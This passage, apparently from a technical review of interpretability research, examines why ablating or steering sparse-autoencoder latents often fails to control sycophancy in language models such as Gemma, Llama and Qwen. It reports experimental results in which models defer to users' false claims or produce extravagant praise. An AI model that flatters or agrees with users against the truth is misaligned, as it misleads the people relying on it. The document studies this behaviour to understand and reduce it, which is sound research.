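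This only works if the features occur in varying combinations. If all 60 always appeared together at strength 1, with directions at right angles, an SAE could replace them with a single latent along their sum. That latent would have a value of about 7.7 (the square root of 60), whereas 60 separate latents would have a total value of 60, so the single latent would have a far smaller sparsity penalty. The weak features must therefore be ones that often appear separately, such as features for politeness or doubt.

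When a signal has redundant copies, ablating one does nothing because another still supplies the signal. Self-repair has a similar result, but the replacement arises only when later components change what they do in response to the edit, as in the backup attention heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

Nonlinear computation can produce the opposite pattern, where ablating a feature works but steering with it does not. Suppose the score is $3ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are features that can each be +1 or −1. Setting $a$ to zero always removes the effect. But raising $a$ makes the model more likely to agree when $b$ is +1 and less likely when $b$ is −1, so no fixed push along $a$ works on every prompt. If the computation is spread over many layers, an edit at one layer removes only what earlier layers have added, and later layers can still use the user's message to add more.

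| Kind of cause | Ablating a few latents at one layer | Steering with one dense direction at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Many weak features | Small effect, roughly in proportion to the number removed | Large effect if the direction combines them |
| Redundant copies | Little or no effect until every copy is gone | Inserting one copy can be enough |
| Self-repair | An immediate effect that later layers partly undo | Later layers may also offset part of the push |
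| Nonlinear computation | Possibly a large effect | Effect varies or reverses between prompts |
| Computation spread over layers | Removes only part of the cause | Can work if the push is strong enough to outweigh later layers |

### Inserting and removing styles of sycophancy

The most direct evidence on sycophancy comes from Jain and colleagues, whose insertion and removal tests gave such different results. They used 948 short situations in which someone is under social pressure, such as a manager asking an employee to approve misleading results. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B responded to each under a neutral system prompt and under the three sycophantic ones.

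Activations for the same situation under two of these prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, because most of the activation reflected the situation. Jain and colleagues therefore subtracted the neutral activation from the sycophantic one. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to extract the leading directions for each style.

| Style | Share of the behavioural shift reproduced by inserting 8 directions at layer 18 | Removal score for 32 directions at layer 22 |
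|---|---|---|
| Ingratiating | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.008 |
| Warm | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 0.063 |
| Conflict-avoiding | 0.40 ± 2.32 | 0.012 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. The ingratiating result is reasonably steady, but the other two vary enormously. A different method of extracting directions raised the ingratiating removal score only to 0.068. At layer 18, where the insertions took place, every removal score was below 0.003.

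Redundancy can explain this pattern, as in the earlier circuit where either of two components is enough. Inserting one copy of a signal into the neutral run supplies the whole effect, but removing that copy from the sycophantic run changes nothing while another remains. A purely additive cause can't explain the pattern, because directions that supply 98 per cent of the behavioural shift when inserted should take away 98 per cent when removed.

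Jain and colleagues likewise conclude that their directions summarise a redundant representation. Some of that redundancy may arise simply because the instruction to behave sycophantically remained in the prompt. They removed the directions only at the prompt's last token and at one layer, so later layers could use the instruction again.

The removal score is scaled so that 100 per cent is the effect of wiping out the whole layer, which does far more than remove sycophancy. A score of 7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that sycophancy fell by 7 per cent.

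A rough calculation suggests that even perfect removal of the sycophancy would have scored very low. Jain and colleagues read predictions directly from the activations at layer 40, close to the output, and found that those for the sycophantic and neutral prompts differed by a KL divergence of only 0.05 to 0.11. Their results for ablating ten attention heads imply that ablating a whole layer causes a divergence of about 1.6 to 3.6, depending on the style. If those figures apply here, an edit that turned the sycophantic prediction into the neutral one would score about 7 per cent for the warm style, 3 per cent for the ingratiating style and 1 per cent for the conflict-avoiding style.

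The measured scores are close to these limits, so the directions may be much more necessary than they appear. The calculation is only approximate because it combines estimates from different tests, but it still makes the contrast between 0.98 and 0.07 weak evidence of redundancy. A better test would remove the directions throughout the reply and score the resulting text for sycophancy, as the insertion test did.

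Jain and colleagues also looked for redundancy by ablating attention heads in pairs. For the warm style, ablating one pair changed the predictions 1.74 times as much as the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. For another pair, the ratio was 0.16. They interpret the first pair as cooperating and the second as backing each other up.

However, if the heads were true backups, removing both should do more damage than the separate removals suggest, which is the reverse of the second result. KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of a small change in the model's scores. Two heads that push equally in the same direction would have a ratio of 2 even without interacting, while two that push in opposite directions would cancel out. The ratios are therefore not a reliable way to detect redundancy.

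### Ablation in larger models

Pandey's work on attention heads is better evidence that ablation can miss a relevant component. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 5,120 heads, 51 of the 72 ranked highest for sycophancy were also among the 72 ranked highest for false statements. Replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages showed no clear effect at this scale, although the same kind of test had shown one in Mistral 7B.

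Other interventions at 70 billion parameters still worked. Copying the shared heads' activations from a clean run into a corrupted run restored the original difference in the model's output, while copying those of random heads did almost nothing. Removing the dense direction for a user's error raised sycophancy in Llama 3.3 70B by 27 percentage points. Ablation alone might have led Pandey to conclude that these heads had nothing to do with sycophancy.

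Pandey attributes the change to redundancy that increases with model size. The results fit this explanation, but they can't distinguish copies that existed before the ablation from self-repair after it. They also do little to explain the weak results of SAE edits on Llama 3.1 8B, which is much closer in size to the models where ablation was still informative.

Ablation does work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in at least one case. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) selected science questions that the model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. They copied activations from the run without an opinion into the run with one, and repeated this with a control prompt that swapped the answers' letters without stating any opinion. The control let them distinguish heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that retrieve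 whichever answer the model is about to give.

The user's opinion began to affect the final token around layer 12, and the model's answer settled from layer 17 onwards. Ablating a small set of the early opinion heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and had little effect on accuracy when no opinion was present. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same on free-form trivia questions, so the heads were not just responding to answer letters.

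This is strong evidence that sycophantic agreement sometimes depends on a small set of components. But in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, a different set of heads was responsible.

A small set of heads may also carry many features, because each head can write many different directions into the residual stream. Ablating a few heads may therefore remove dozens of features. Conversely, Jain and colleagues found that the ingratiating style was the easiest to reproduce with a few directions, yet they found no attention head that mattered specifically for it.

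The interpretation of an SAE edit depends on the layer where it is made. Kumarappan and Mujoo edited latents at layer 19 of the same Llama model, slightly after the layer where Chen and colleagues found that its answer starts to settle. If the answer starts to settle at a similar layer under pressure from a panel of jurors, some of the user's or jurors' influence had already become part of the answer before the edit. Latents that represent the opinion itself might be more useful at an earlier layer.

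### Information a model has but does not act on

A distributed cause could also explain why a property can be easy to read from a model's activations but hard to change. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 400 medical triage cases, 144 of which doctors considered hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct identified only 65 of the hazardous cases, while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

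Basu and colleagues then tried to turn the 79 missed hazards into correct detections. In one method, they used an SAE at layer 14, where 3,695 of the 16,384 latents were associated with hazards. They clamped the top 20 to their average values in correctly detected cases, or to twice those values. In another method, they added a dense vector at layer 23. This vector was the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards, scaled to length 1.

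| Edit | Missed hazards corrected, out of 79 | Correct detections lost, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard latents, at either strength | 0 | 0 |
| Random latents | 0 | 0 |
| Dense vector, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Dense vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

A third method added a similar difference vector at layer 22. At strength 5, it corrected 16 missed hazards and lost 5 detections. The team also tested Steerling-8B, a different model that Guide Labs built around named medical concepts. Suppressing hazard concepts in that model corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than suppressing random concepts.

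Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the SAE edit, but they didn't measure this, and the SAE's poor quality could be a simpler explanation. They trained it on only 62,662 token activations, all from the 400 test cases, and it used an average of 1,455 latents per token. Twenty latents may have been a tiny part of such a dense code. Changing random latents also had exactly no effect on the results, so the experiment can't show that hazard latents in particular have no influence.

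The gap between what the model represents and what it does is also smaller than it looks. An AUROC of 98 per cent and a detection rate of 45 per cent measure different things, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. Reading the model's answers less strictly raised its detection rate to 73 per cent. The probe may also have relied partly on the source of each case. A doctor wrote half the cases, and 66 per cent of those were hazardous, compared with 6 per cent of the real patient messages in the other half. A probe that recognised only the source of a case would have an AUROC of about 83 per cent.

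The most useful result came from the dense vector, which at high strength corrected about a quarter of the missed hazards with relatively little damage. The activations therefore did contain a direction that partly controls the behaviour. This direction could be one component of a larger distributed cause, or just a rough estimate of a better direction.

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a similar gap with a single latent in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The study looked for latents that distinguish people, places and other entities the model knows from ones it doesn't. The best latent, at layer 31, had an AUROC of 0.814, not significantly different from the 0.887 of a dense probe. But steering that latent had no effect on whether the model appropriately declined to answer.

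Ablating 200 latents together, about 0.3 per cent of the dictionary, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations away from that of ablating random sets, as the many-weak-features account predicts. The ablation did not make the model better at detecting gaps in its knowledge. On known entities, incorrect answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent and correct answers fell from 8 per cent to zero. Vicentino concludes that the latents induce hallucination instead of calibrating the model's confidence. In sycophancy experiments, agreement could similarly fall after ablating hundreds of latents because answers get worse in general, so accuracy needs checking too.

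### One latent with many effects

Steering is easier if a latent changes the output in the same way whenever it is active. Hoang and colleagues tested whether latents do this by removing the same latent on many prompts and comparing the changes in the model's next-token scores. If the changes point in nearly the same direction, the latent has one consistent effect. They used three types of SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents.

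Very few latents involved in recalling which country a city belongs to had one consistent direction of effect. Among those active on enough prompts to analyse, the counts were 5 of 7,715 in a ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK SAE, and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE. Larger shares (14, 36 and 30 per cent respectively) had effects that stayed within a few dimensions or showed some other simple structure.

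Latents involved in following patterns within a prompt were even less consistent. Hoang and colleagues made 239 selections of such latents across four tasks and the three SAEs, and only three of those selections had a single direction of effect. This makes sense for a task such as copying, because the word that needs a higher score changes with the prompt.

The same reasoning limits what we can conclude about sycophancy from these results, because consistency in next-token scores is a stricter requirement than consistency in behaviour. A latent that made a model agree with the user would raise the score for "yes" in one conversation, "B" in another and "Sydney" in a third. It would look inconsistent in this analysis even though it would be a very effective way to control sycophancy.

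The study also contains some of the best evidence that a few latents can carry a behaviour. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to pairs of trigger words, and the model must give the right label when a pair appears among other words. Ablating nine latents from the TopK SAE, with the reconstruction error added back, cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Ablating random sets of nine latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average.

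With the ReLU SAE, ablating 25 latents chosen by the same rule lowered accuracy only to 76.5 per cent, on the same model, layer and task. A behaviour can thus look concentrated in one dictionary and much more distributed in another, so a failed ablation with a single SAE is weak evidence about how the model works.

### Does one effective direction refute the argument?

One objection is that dense directions often change sycophancy. Subtracting one made Llama 3.1 8B much less likely to follow its jurors, and removing another made Gemma 2 27B agree with users every time. If moving an activation along one direction changes the behaviour this much, the cause seems to be low-dimensional, even if a dictionary splits it among many latents.

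This is a good objection to the claim that distributed behaviour offers no lever at all. But it doesn't refute the claim that no small set of latents controls it, because one direction can combine any number of features. Let feature $i$ have strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, with all directions of length 1 and at right angles, and let $w_i$ be its effect on the score $m$. Then

$$m = \sum_i w_i f_i = g \cdot x, \qquad g = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

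In the earlier example, $g$ combines 60 directions with weights of 0.05. Everything that affects the score lies along $g$, yet no single feature contributes more than a sixtieth of it. Any score that is a weighted sum of features has such a direction, so finding one doesn't show whether the score depends on three features or 300.

The objection is stronger against other kinds of distributed cause. If later layers fully repaired every edit, removing a direction could not have had such a large effect in Gemma 2 27B. If sycophancy depended entirely on products of features, like $3ab$, one fixed direction shouldn't work across many prompts. Redundant copies are harder to rule out, because a difference-of-means direction can include every copy at that layer, so removing the direction removes them all.

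In the insertion test by Jain and colleagues, a single direction was not enough to reproduce most of the ingratiating shift. One direction reproduced 0.36 of it, four reproduced 0.92 and eight reproduced 0.98. Eight is still a small number of dimensions in a space of thousands.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of steering depends heavily on where in the model the direction is applied. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, challenged each answer with doubts such as "are you sure?", and measured the accuracy of the second answer. A probe on Gemma's residual stream identified sycophantic replies with 99.6 per cent accuracy, but steering with a residual-stream probe direction had only a modest effect.

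| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B, accuracy after challenge | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| Directions in selected attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |

The most successful intervention used a separate direction for each selected head, so it doesn't show that one direction is enough. The weak residual-stream result doesn't prove that the cause is distributed either, because a direction that works well as a probe may not work well for steering.

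If dense directions are sums of many features, they should rarely correspond to one obvious latent. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested four ways of making steering vectors for 950 concepts at five layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When Shukla decomposed the vectors with SAEs, the latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time. This is consistent with each direction being a sum of many features. But the bias problem that Mayne and colleagues found would also produce poor matches if Shukla passed the vectors directly through an encoder.

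The clamping experiment on Llama 3.1 8B perhaps comes closest to what the many-weak-features account predicts for sycophancy, since editing 100 latents may have weakened the jurors' influence about as much as subtracting a dense direction did. However, 100 latents is hardly a small set, and Kumarappan and Mujoo didn't test whether five or ten of them would have produced most of the effect.

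## The case that the tests themselves are at fault

The missing-feature and distributed-cause explanations both depend on the failed edit having been a fair test, which it may not have been. Even if a single latent drives a model's sycophancy, an intervention would fail if the researcher picked a different latent, or picked the right one but changed it in the wrong direction, too weakly or at the wrong token. It could also fail because the dictionary's latents don't match the features the model uses, however good the reconstruction. If mistakes like these are common, most failed edits are weak evidence for either explanation.

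### Choosing latents by when they fire

Most of the sycophancy studies chose latents by measures of their activity, such as how much it changed under pressure. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores can't, in general, predict what an edit will do.

In their simplest example, two coordinates always take the same value, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly across any set of recorded prompts, with a slope of 1, but raising it alone doesn't change the output. It is impossible to discover this from the recordings, because no ordinary prompt moves one coordinate without the other.

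A latent that fires when a user sounds insistent could rise and fall with the model's deference while the later layers respond to some other direction that usually moves with it. Guo and colleagues prove that if an edit moves activations in a direction along which the recorded prompts never differ, the recordings are compatible with the edit having an effect of any size and either sign. A large, varied set of prompts leaves fewer such directions. Their test groups had at most eleven prompts each, so almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts' activations varied.

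The alternative is to use $g$, the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the activation. Ablating latent $i$ at one token changes the activation by $-f_i(x)\,d_i$, so the average effect on the score is approximately

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot g(x)\right]$$

A latent affects the model's output only if it is active and later layers respond to its decoder direction. Selecting latents by activity uses only $f_i$ and ignores how later layers respond to the direction.

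Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as recalling capitals and subtracting numbers. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe on the latent's activity was right in only 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored below 50 per cent because it often predicted no effect, which counted as wrong. It read only the final token, and many of the latents fired only on earlier ones.

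The gradient was also better for choosing between latents. In 28 comparisons, it picked the latent with the largest steering effect 16 times, while an importance test based on activity did so three times and the probe once. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the latent that the importance test ranked first barely changed that probability, but ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

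The gradient also has limits, because it describes the effect of small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered latents at five times their maximum activation, the strength Templeton and colleagues used to get extravagant praise from Claude, the gradient's estimates were off by more than half for most latents. None of the tasks involved sycophancy, although the method could easily be applied to it by using the score for "agree" minus the score for "disagree" as the output.

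In *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features* (2025), Arad and colleagues had already argued for choosing latents by their effect on the output. They found that choosing them by their activity rarely picks out the same ones.

### The dispute over AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that SAE latents are poor tools for steering. The benchmark takes 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents and tests how well different methods can detect each concept in text and insert it into a chat model's replies. A language model rates each steered reply from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

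The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
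| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. The linear probe, which doesn't use an SAE, shows the same gap, as it was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A search for the latent that best separates sycophantic from honest replies could easily find one that detects sycophancy well but is poor for steering.

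Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the SAEs' weakness to the labels, which a language model wrote. The labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, so a latent could get a low score for failing to produce something it never represented.

In their May 2026 reply, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels with ones based on human tagging. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and rarely in others. They dropped rare tags, used Arad and colleagues' output score to remove latents with little effect, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

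| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 labels written by a language model | Tags that forum users gave their posts |
| Choice of latent | The latent with that label, or the best detector | The best-matching pairs of latent and tag, filtered by output score |
| Layers | 10 and 20 of the 2B model, 20 and 31 of the 9B model | 17 and 32 of the 9B model |
| Sparsity | Higher L0 | L0 of about 10 or 11 |
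| Edit | Adding a multiple of the decoder direction | Clamping the latent, with the error added back |

With these changes, SAE steering came close to the original benchmark's LoRA scores for several forums but still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen show their scores only in charts. In the original results for Gemma 2 9B, LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the two layers, and SAEs scored 0.191 and 0.140, so the SAE scores would have to roughly triple or quadruple to match LoRA.

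Sparsity doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because SAEs with a higher L0 did about as well in the new setup. The output score helped only modestly. Jørgensen and Hansen also point to steering strength. They say the original benchmark used one value for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. The clearest evidence that better selection helped is that the chosen latents steered better than random ones even under their old labels.

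However, the new concepts were also easier. Prompting scores rose too, probably because a model can work "baseball" into a reply more easily than many of the original labels. Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best pairs and ignore every tag without a good latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for each concept on a fixed list. The reply therefore shows that Gemma Scope contains many latents that steer well, but not that it has one for every concept. A researcher studying sycophancy has already chosen the concept, so the original benchmark is closer to their situation.

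The result also didn't carry over to Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with which Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well. And an inserted topic is much easier to recognise than a change in honesty. In one of their successes, the model correctly translates "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then warns the user to drink responsibly, because the latent stands for alcohol.

### Editing the right latent badly

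A good choice of latent can still give a null result if the edit has the wrong sign. For example, ablation can't raise the latents that became inactive in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment. A subtler sign error occurred during the work for *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. The code matched latents to features by the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so a latent pointing in exactly the opposite direction counted as a match. The steering test then always increased the latent. For a negative match, this pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU clipped it, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Decreasing the latent instead produced the expected rise in output.

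Steering strength also affects the results. Wu and colleagues found that with every method they tried, stronger steering made replies follow the user's instruction less well. When they steered in the earlier layers, the concept became more noticeable at first and then less so as strength increased. An experiment that uses only one strength could therefore steer too weakly or too strongly.

Edits also have to be applied at the tokens where the latent is active. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, Guo and colleagues found that about a third of the latents they selected had a noticeable estimated effect that the final-token probe missed, and almost none of these fired on the final token. A latent that responds to a user's false claim may likewise fire while the model is processing the claim and be inactive by the time the answer begins, in which case ablating it only during the answer would have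 no effect.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

The true features of real models aren't known, so *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses a tiny artificial network to test whether an SAE latent that matches a feature also affects it. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them. For each of the 22, the paper finds the SAE latent with the closest decoder direction, presents the feature on its own 500 times, ablates the latent and measures the effect on the network's output.

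In a weak SAE with 13 active latents per input, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present. Ablating them had no effect because they were already at zero. In a better SAE with four active latents per input, two of the 22 never fired when their feature was present. Both lay almost exactly along their feature's line, with absolute cosine similarities above 0.9999.

According to the abstract, the 17 latents passed the usual threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.90, but the paper reports only one of them above it, so most were probably poor matches. In a later run, which ended with different weights, 18 of the weak SAE's latents passed the threshold, and three of those never fired. Three in 18 is a better estimate of how often a well-matched latent is inert, although it comes from one small network.

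The weak SAE was also far better at reconstruction. Over three training runs, SAEs with 13 active latents had an average error about 34 times smaller than those with four. But only 11 per cent of the features had a good match in the SAEs with 13 active latents, compared with all of them in the SAEs with four. Using more latents per input makes reconstruction easier but can leave each latent a mixture of features, so choosing the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error would have meant choosing the one that matched fewer features.

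The two perfect matches never fired because the network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. The SAE learned one latent for each pair, and because latents can't be negative, each latent fired for only one feature in its pair. Ablating the latent had no effect on the other feature, but setting it to a negative value strongly raised that feature. In one case, the effect on the intended feature was 310 times the average effect on the others.

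Sycophancy could work like this if a model represented deferring and standing firm as opposite ends of one line. An SAE might then learn a latent that fires only when the model stands firm. Ablating that latent on sycophantic replies would do nothing, even though its direction was the right one to steer along.

The audit's test on a real model is too small to give a useful rate. Of 83 concepts in GPT-2, only seven had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so a closest match can be nearly meaningless.

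### Whether the latents are features at all

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the true features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. Some features were thousands of times more common than others. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0, though the right values aren't known for a real model.

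All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of which were the most common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent, while the other three recovered almost none despite explaining about 67 per cent of the variance.

This was a hard test because the activations had only about 100 dimensions. That is roughly what it takes to recover 20 active features out of 3,200, by the earlier rule of thumb of $s\log(m/s)$. Features may be easier to recover in real models, which have thousands of dimensions. But the TopK result shows that the features were recoverable in the simpler case, and the three other designs missed them despite respectable reconstruction scores.

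For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose learning they had restricted. They either fixed the encoder or decoder at random values or let each decoder direction move only a little from its random starting point. They tested whether swapping latents could edit a fact cleanly, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying Parisians speak French. The table shows results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

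| Dictionary | FVE | Causal-editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 |
| Directions within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 79% | 0.73 |
| Directions within a cosine of 0.95 of their random start | 69% | 0.68 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 57% | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 |

The partly random dictionary in the second row matched the trained one, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point, which is a very strong alignment in a space of thousands of dimensions. The third row is stronger evidence, because the same calculation limits the alignment to about 0.31, yet the score fell only to 0.68. Dictionaries with a fully random decoder or encoder did clearly worse on this layer.

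Every dictionary, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on a later layer of the same model and on a layer of Llama 3 8B. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing could score 0.5. On those two layers, the test may show only that none of the dictionaries could edit facts well.

The editing method can also combine many latents, because it uses a trained mask to select which ones to swap. Together, tens of thousands of almost random directions can approximate nearly any change to an activation. A successful edit with many latents therefore doesn't show that any one of them is a feature, so a sycophancy experiment would need a partly random dictionary as a control. The same results make a failed edit harder to interpret. If a dictionary can explain 79 per cent of the variance with mostly random directions,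 a high FVE is little assurance that it has a latent for sycophancy.

### Why equal reconstruction doesn't fix the latents

There is a simple mathematical reason why reconstruction can't settle which latents are right. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, set it out for a linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU and no sparsity penalty. Let the columns of $W$ be its decoder directions, all of length 1 and at right angles, so that the code is $z = W^\top x$ and the reconstruction is $WW^\top x$. Now rotate the directions among themselves with a rotation matrix $Q$, giving $W' = WQ$. Since $QQ^\top$ is the identity,

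$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

Both autoencoders give the same reconstruction of every activation. Their codes differ, because $z' = Q^\top z$, so information held in one latent of $z$ can be spread over many latents of $z'$.

Suppose that the first of two coordinates makes a model defer to the user, and the activation is (3, 0). An autoencoder with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the code (3, 0), and ablating its first latent removes the deference completely. Rotating the directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with the code (2.12, −2.12). The reconstruction is still perfect, but ablating the first latent now leaves (1.5, −1.5), so half of the deference remains and the second coordinate has needlessly changed from 0 to −1.5. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the deference has a distributed cause.

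Sparsity rules out many of these rotations. The original code uses one latent with a strength of 3, while the rotated code uses two with a total strength of 4.24, so a sparsity penalty favours the original. SAEs also can't directly use the negative value in the rotated code. If deference usually occurs without the property in the second coordinate, sparsity pushes the SAE towards the right direction.

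But sparsity favours directions that describe the data concisely, which may not be the directions that later layers use. If the two properties nearly always occurred together at equal strength, the sparsest code would use the single direction (0.71, 0.71). Ablating that latent would remove the deference as intended, but it would also remove the other property, so the latent's label would be misleading. Training may also fail to find the sparsest description, as it did for three of the four SAE designs on the artificial data.

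Gupte and colleagues found signs of the problem in real SAEs. They trained Pythia 160M on its own output for five generations, then fine-tuned the original SAE on each new version of the model. Fine-tuning mostly restored the reconstruction. Probes that used every latent also recovered, but probes limited to the best one, two or five latents didn't. The information was still there but was spread across more latents. On Gemma 2 2B the results varied between layers, so the effect doesn't always occur.

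### Absorption and the limits of the encoder

The sparsity penalty itself sometimes keeps a latent from activating when its feature is present. In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified in SAEs for language models, a general latent does not activate in cases that a more specific latent covers. Suppose a model has one feature for agreeing with a false claim and another for agreeing with a false arithmetic claim, so that the second never occurs without the first. Suppose also that both features have strength 1 and that their directions are at right angles.

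For a false arithmetic claim such as "18 − 12 = 5", an SAE could use two latents, a general one for false claims and a specific one for arithmetic, with a total strength of 2. Or it could give the specific latent a direction that combines both features, which reconstructs the activation equally well with a single latent of strength 1.41 and therefore has a lower sparsity penalty. The general latent would then fire on false claims about history or geography but not on the arithmetic claim. Ablating it would reduce sycophancy on some questions but not on arithmetic.

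*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* notes that changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't solve absorption. Whether absorption affects sycophancy latents is an open question. If it does, it would produce the kind of partial failure that seems to suggest a distributed cause.

The encoder also computes each latent separately, from a weighted sum of the activation, even though the best sparse code depends on all the latents together. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (4, 3). The activation is exactly five times the second direction, so one latent is enough to represent it. But an encoder that takes dot products gets 4 for the first latent and 5 for the second, so both fire unless the first has a very high threshold. Training could fix this for two latents by giving the first different encoder weights, but no choice of weights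 can cancel every overlap among tens of thousands of latents in a few thousand dimensions.

The gap between the encoder's code and the best one varies widely between SAEs. In the toy network, the same audit kept the active latents fixed and recalculated only their strengths. For an SAE with the usual penalty on total strength, this cut the reconstruction error by 91 per cent and raised the strengths by an average of 22.5 per cent. If the new strengths are right, ablating a typical latent at its original strength would leave nearly a fifth of its contribution in place. For a TopK SAE, the error fell by 65 per cent with almost no change in average strength.

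In Gemma 2, by contrast, Engels and colleagues' more powerful search for a code barely reduced the error. But two codes can have almost the same error and use different latents, so a small improvement doesn't show that the encoder's latents were the right ones.

### What a failure at high fidelity can show

Even if an SAE explains nearly all of the variance, editing its sycophancy latents can have no effect because the researcher chose the wrong ones. A null result therefore doesn't show that the cause of sycophancy is distributed. Sycophancy could still depend on a single feature that the dictionary has split between latents, absorbed into more specific ones, or represented with a latent that the researcher overlooked.

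A failed intervention is stronger evidence for a distributed cause when researchers can reliably find and edit the right latent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one latent drives sycophancy. If a researcher finds it half the time and then edits it properly 80 per cent of the time, the intervention fails 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the intervention always fails if the cause is distributed. Starting from even odds, one failure would raise the odds of a distributed cause to only 5 to 3. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the intervention would fail only 19 per cent of the time, and a failure would raise the odds to about 5 to 1.

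Any failed experiment can be blamed on the choice of latents, so the faulty-test explanation is useful only if it predicts that a better choice or a better edit should succeed in the same dictionary. This has sometimes happened for other behaviours. In Bărbălau and colleagues' experiments on images, the choice of latents determined whether zeroing them reduced or increased the gender skew. The evidence for sycophancy is weaker because the two studies that shared the Goodfire dictionary measured different behaviours.

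## Whether better reconstruction yields more causal features

If edits to sycophancy latents fail because the feature is missing from the dictionary, then a dictionary that reconstructs activations better should contain latents that work better for ablation and steering. Researchers can improve reconstruction by giving an SAE more latents, letting it use more of them at once, training it on different text or with a different objective, or computing its code more carefully. Papers on these methods nearly always report a fidelity score, but far fewer report a causal test, and the two kinds of score often do not improve together.

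### More latents

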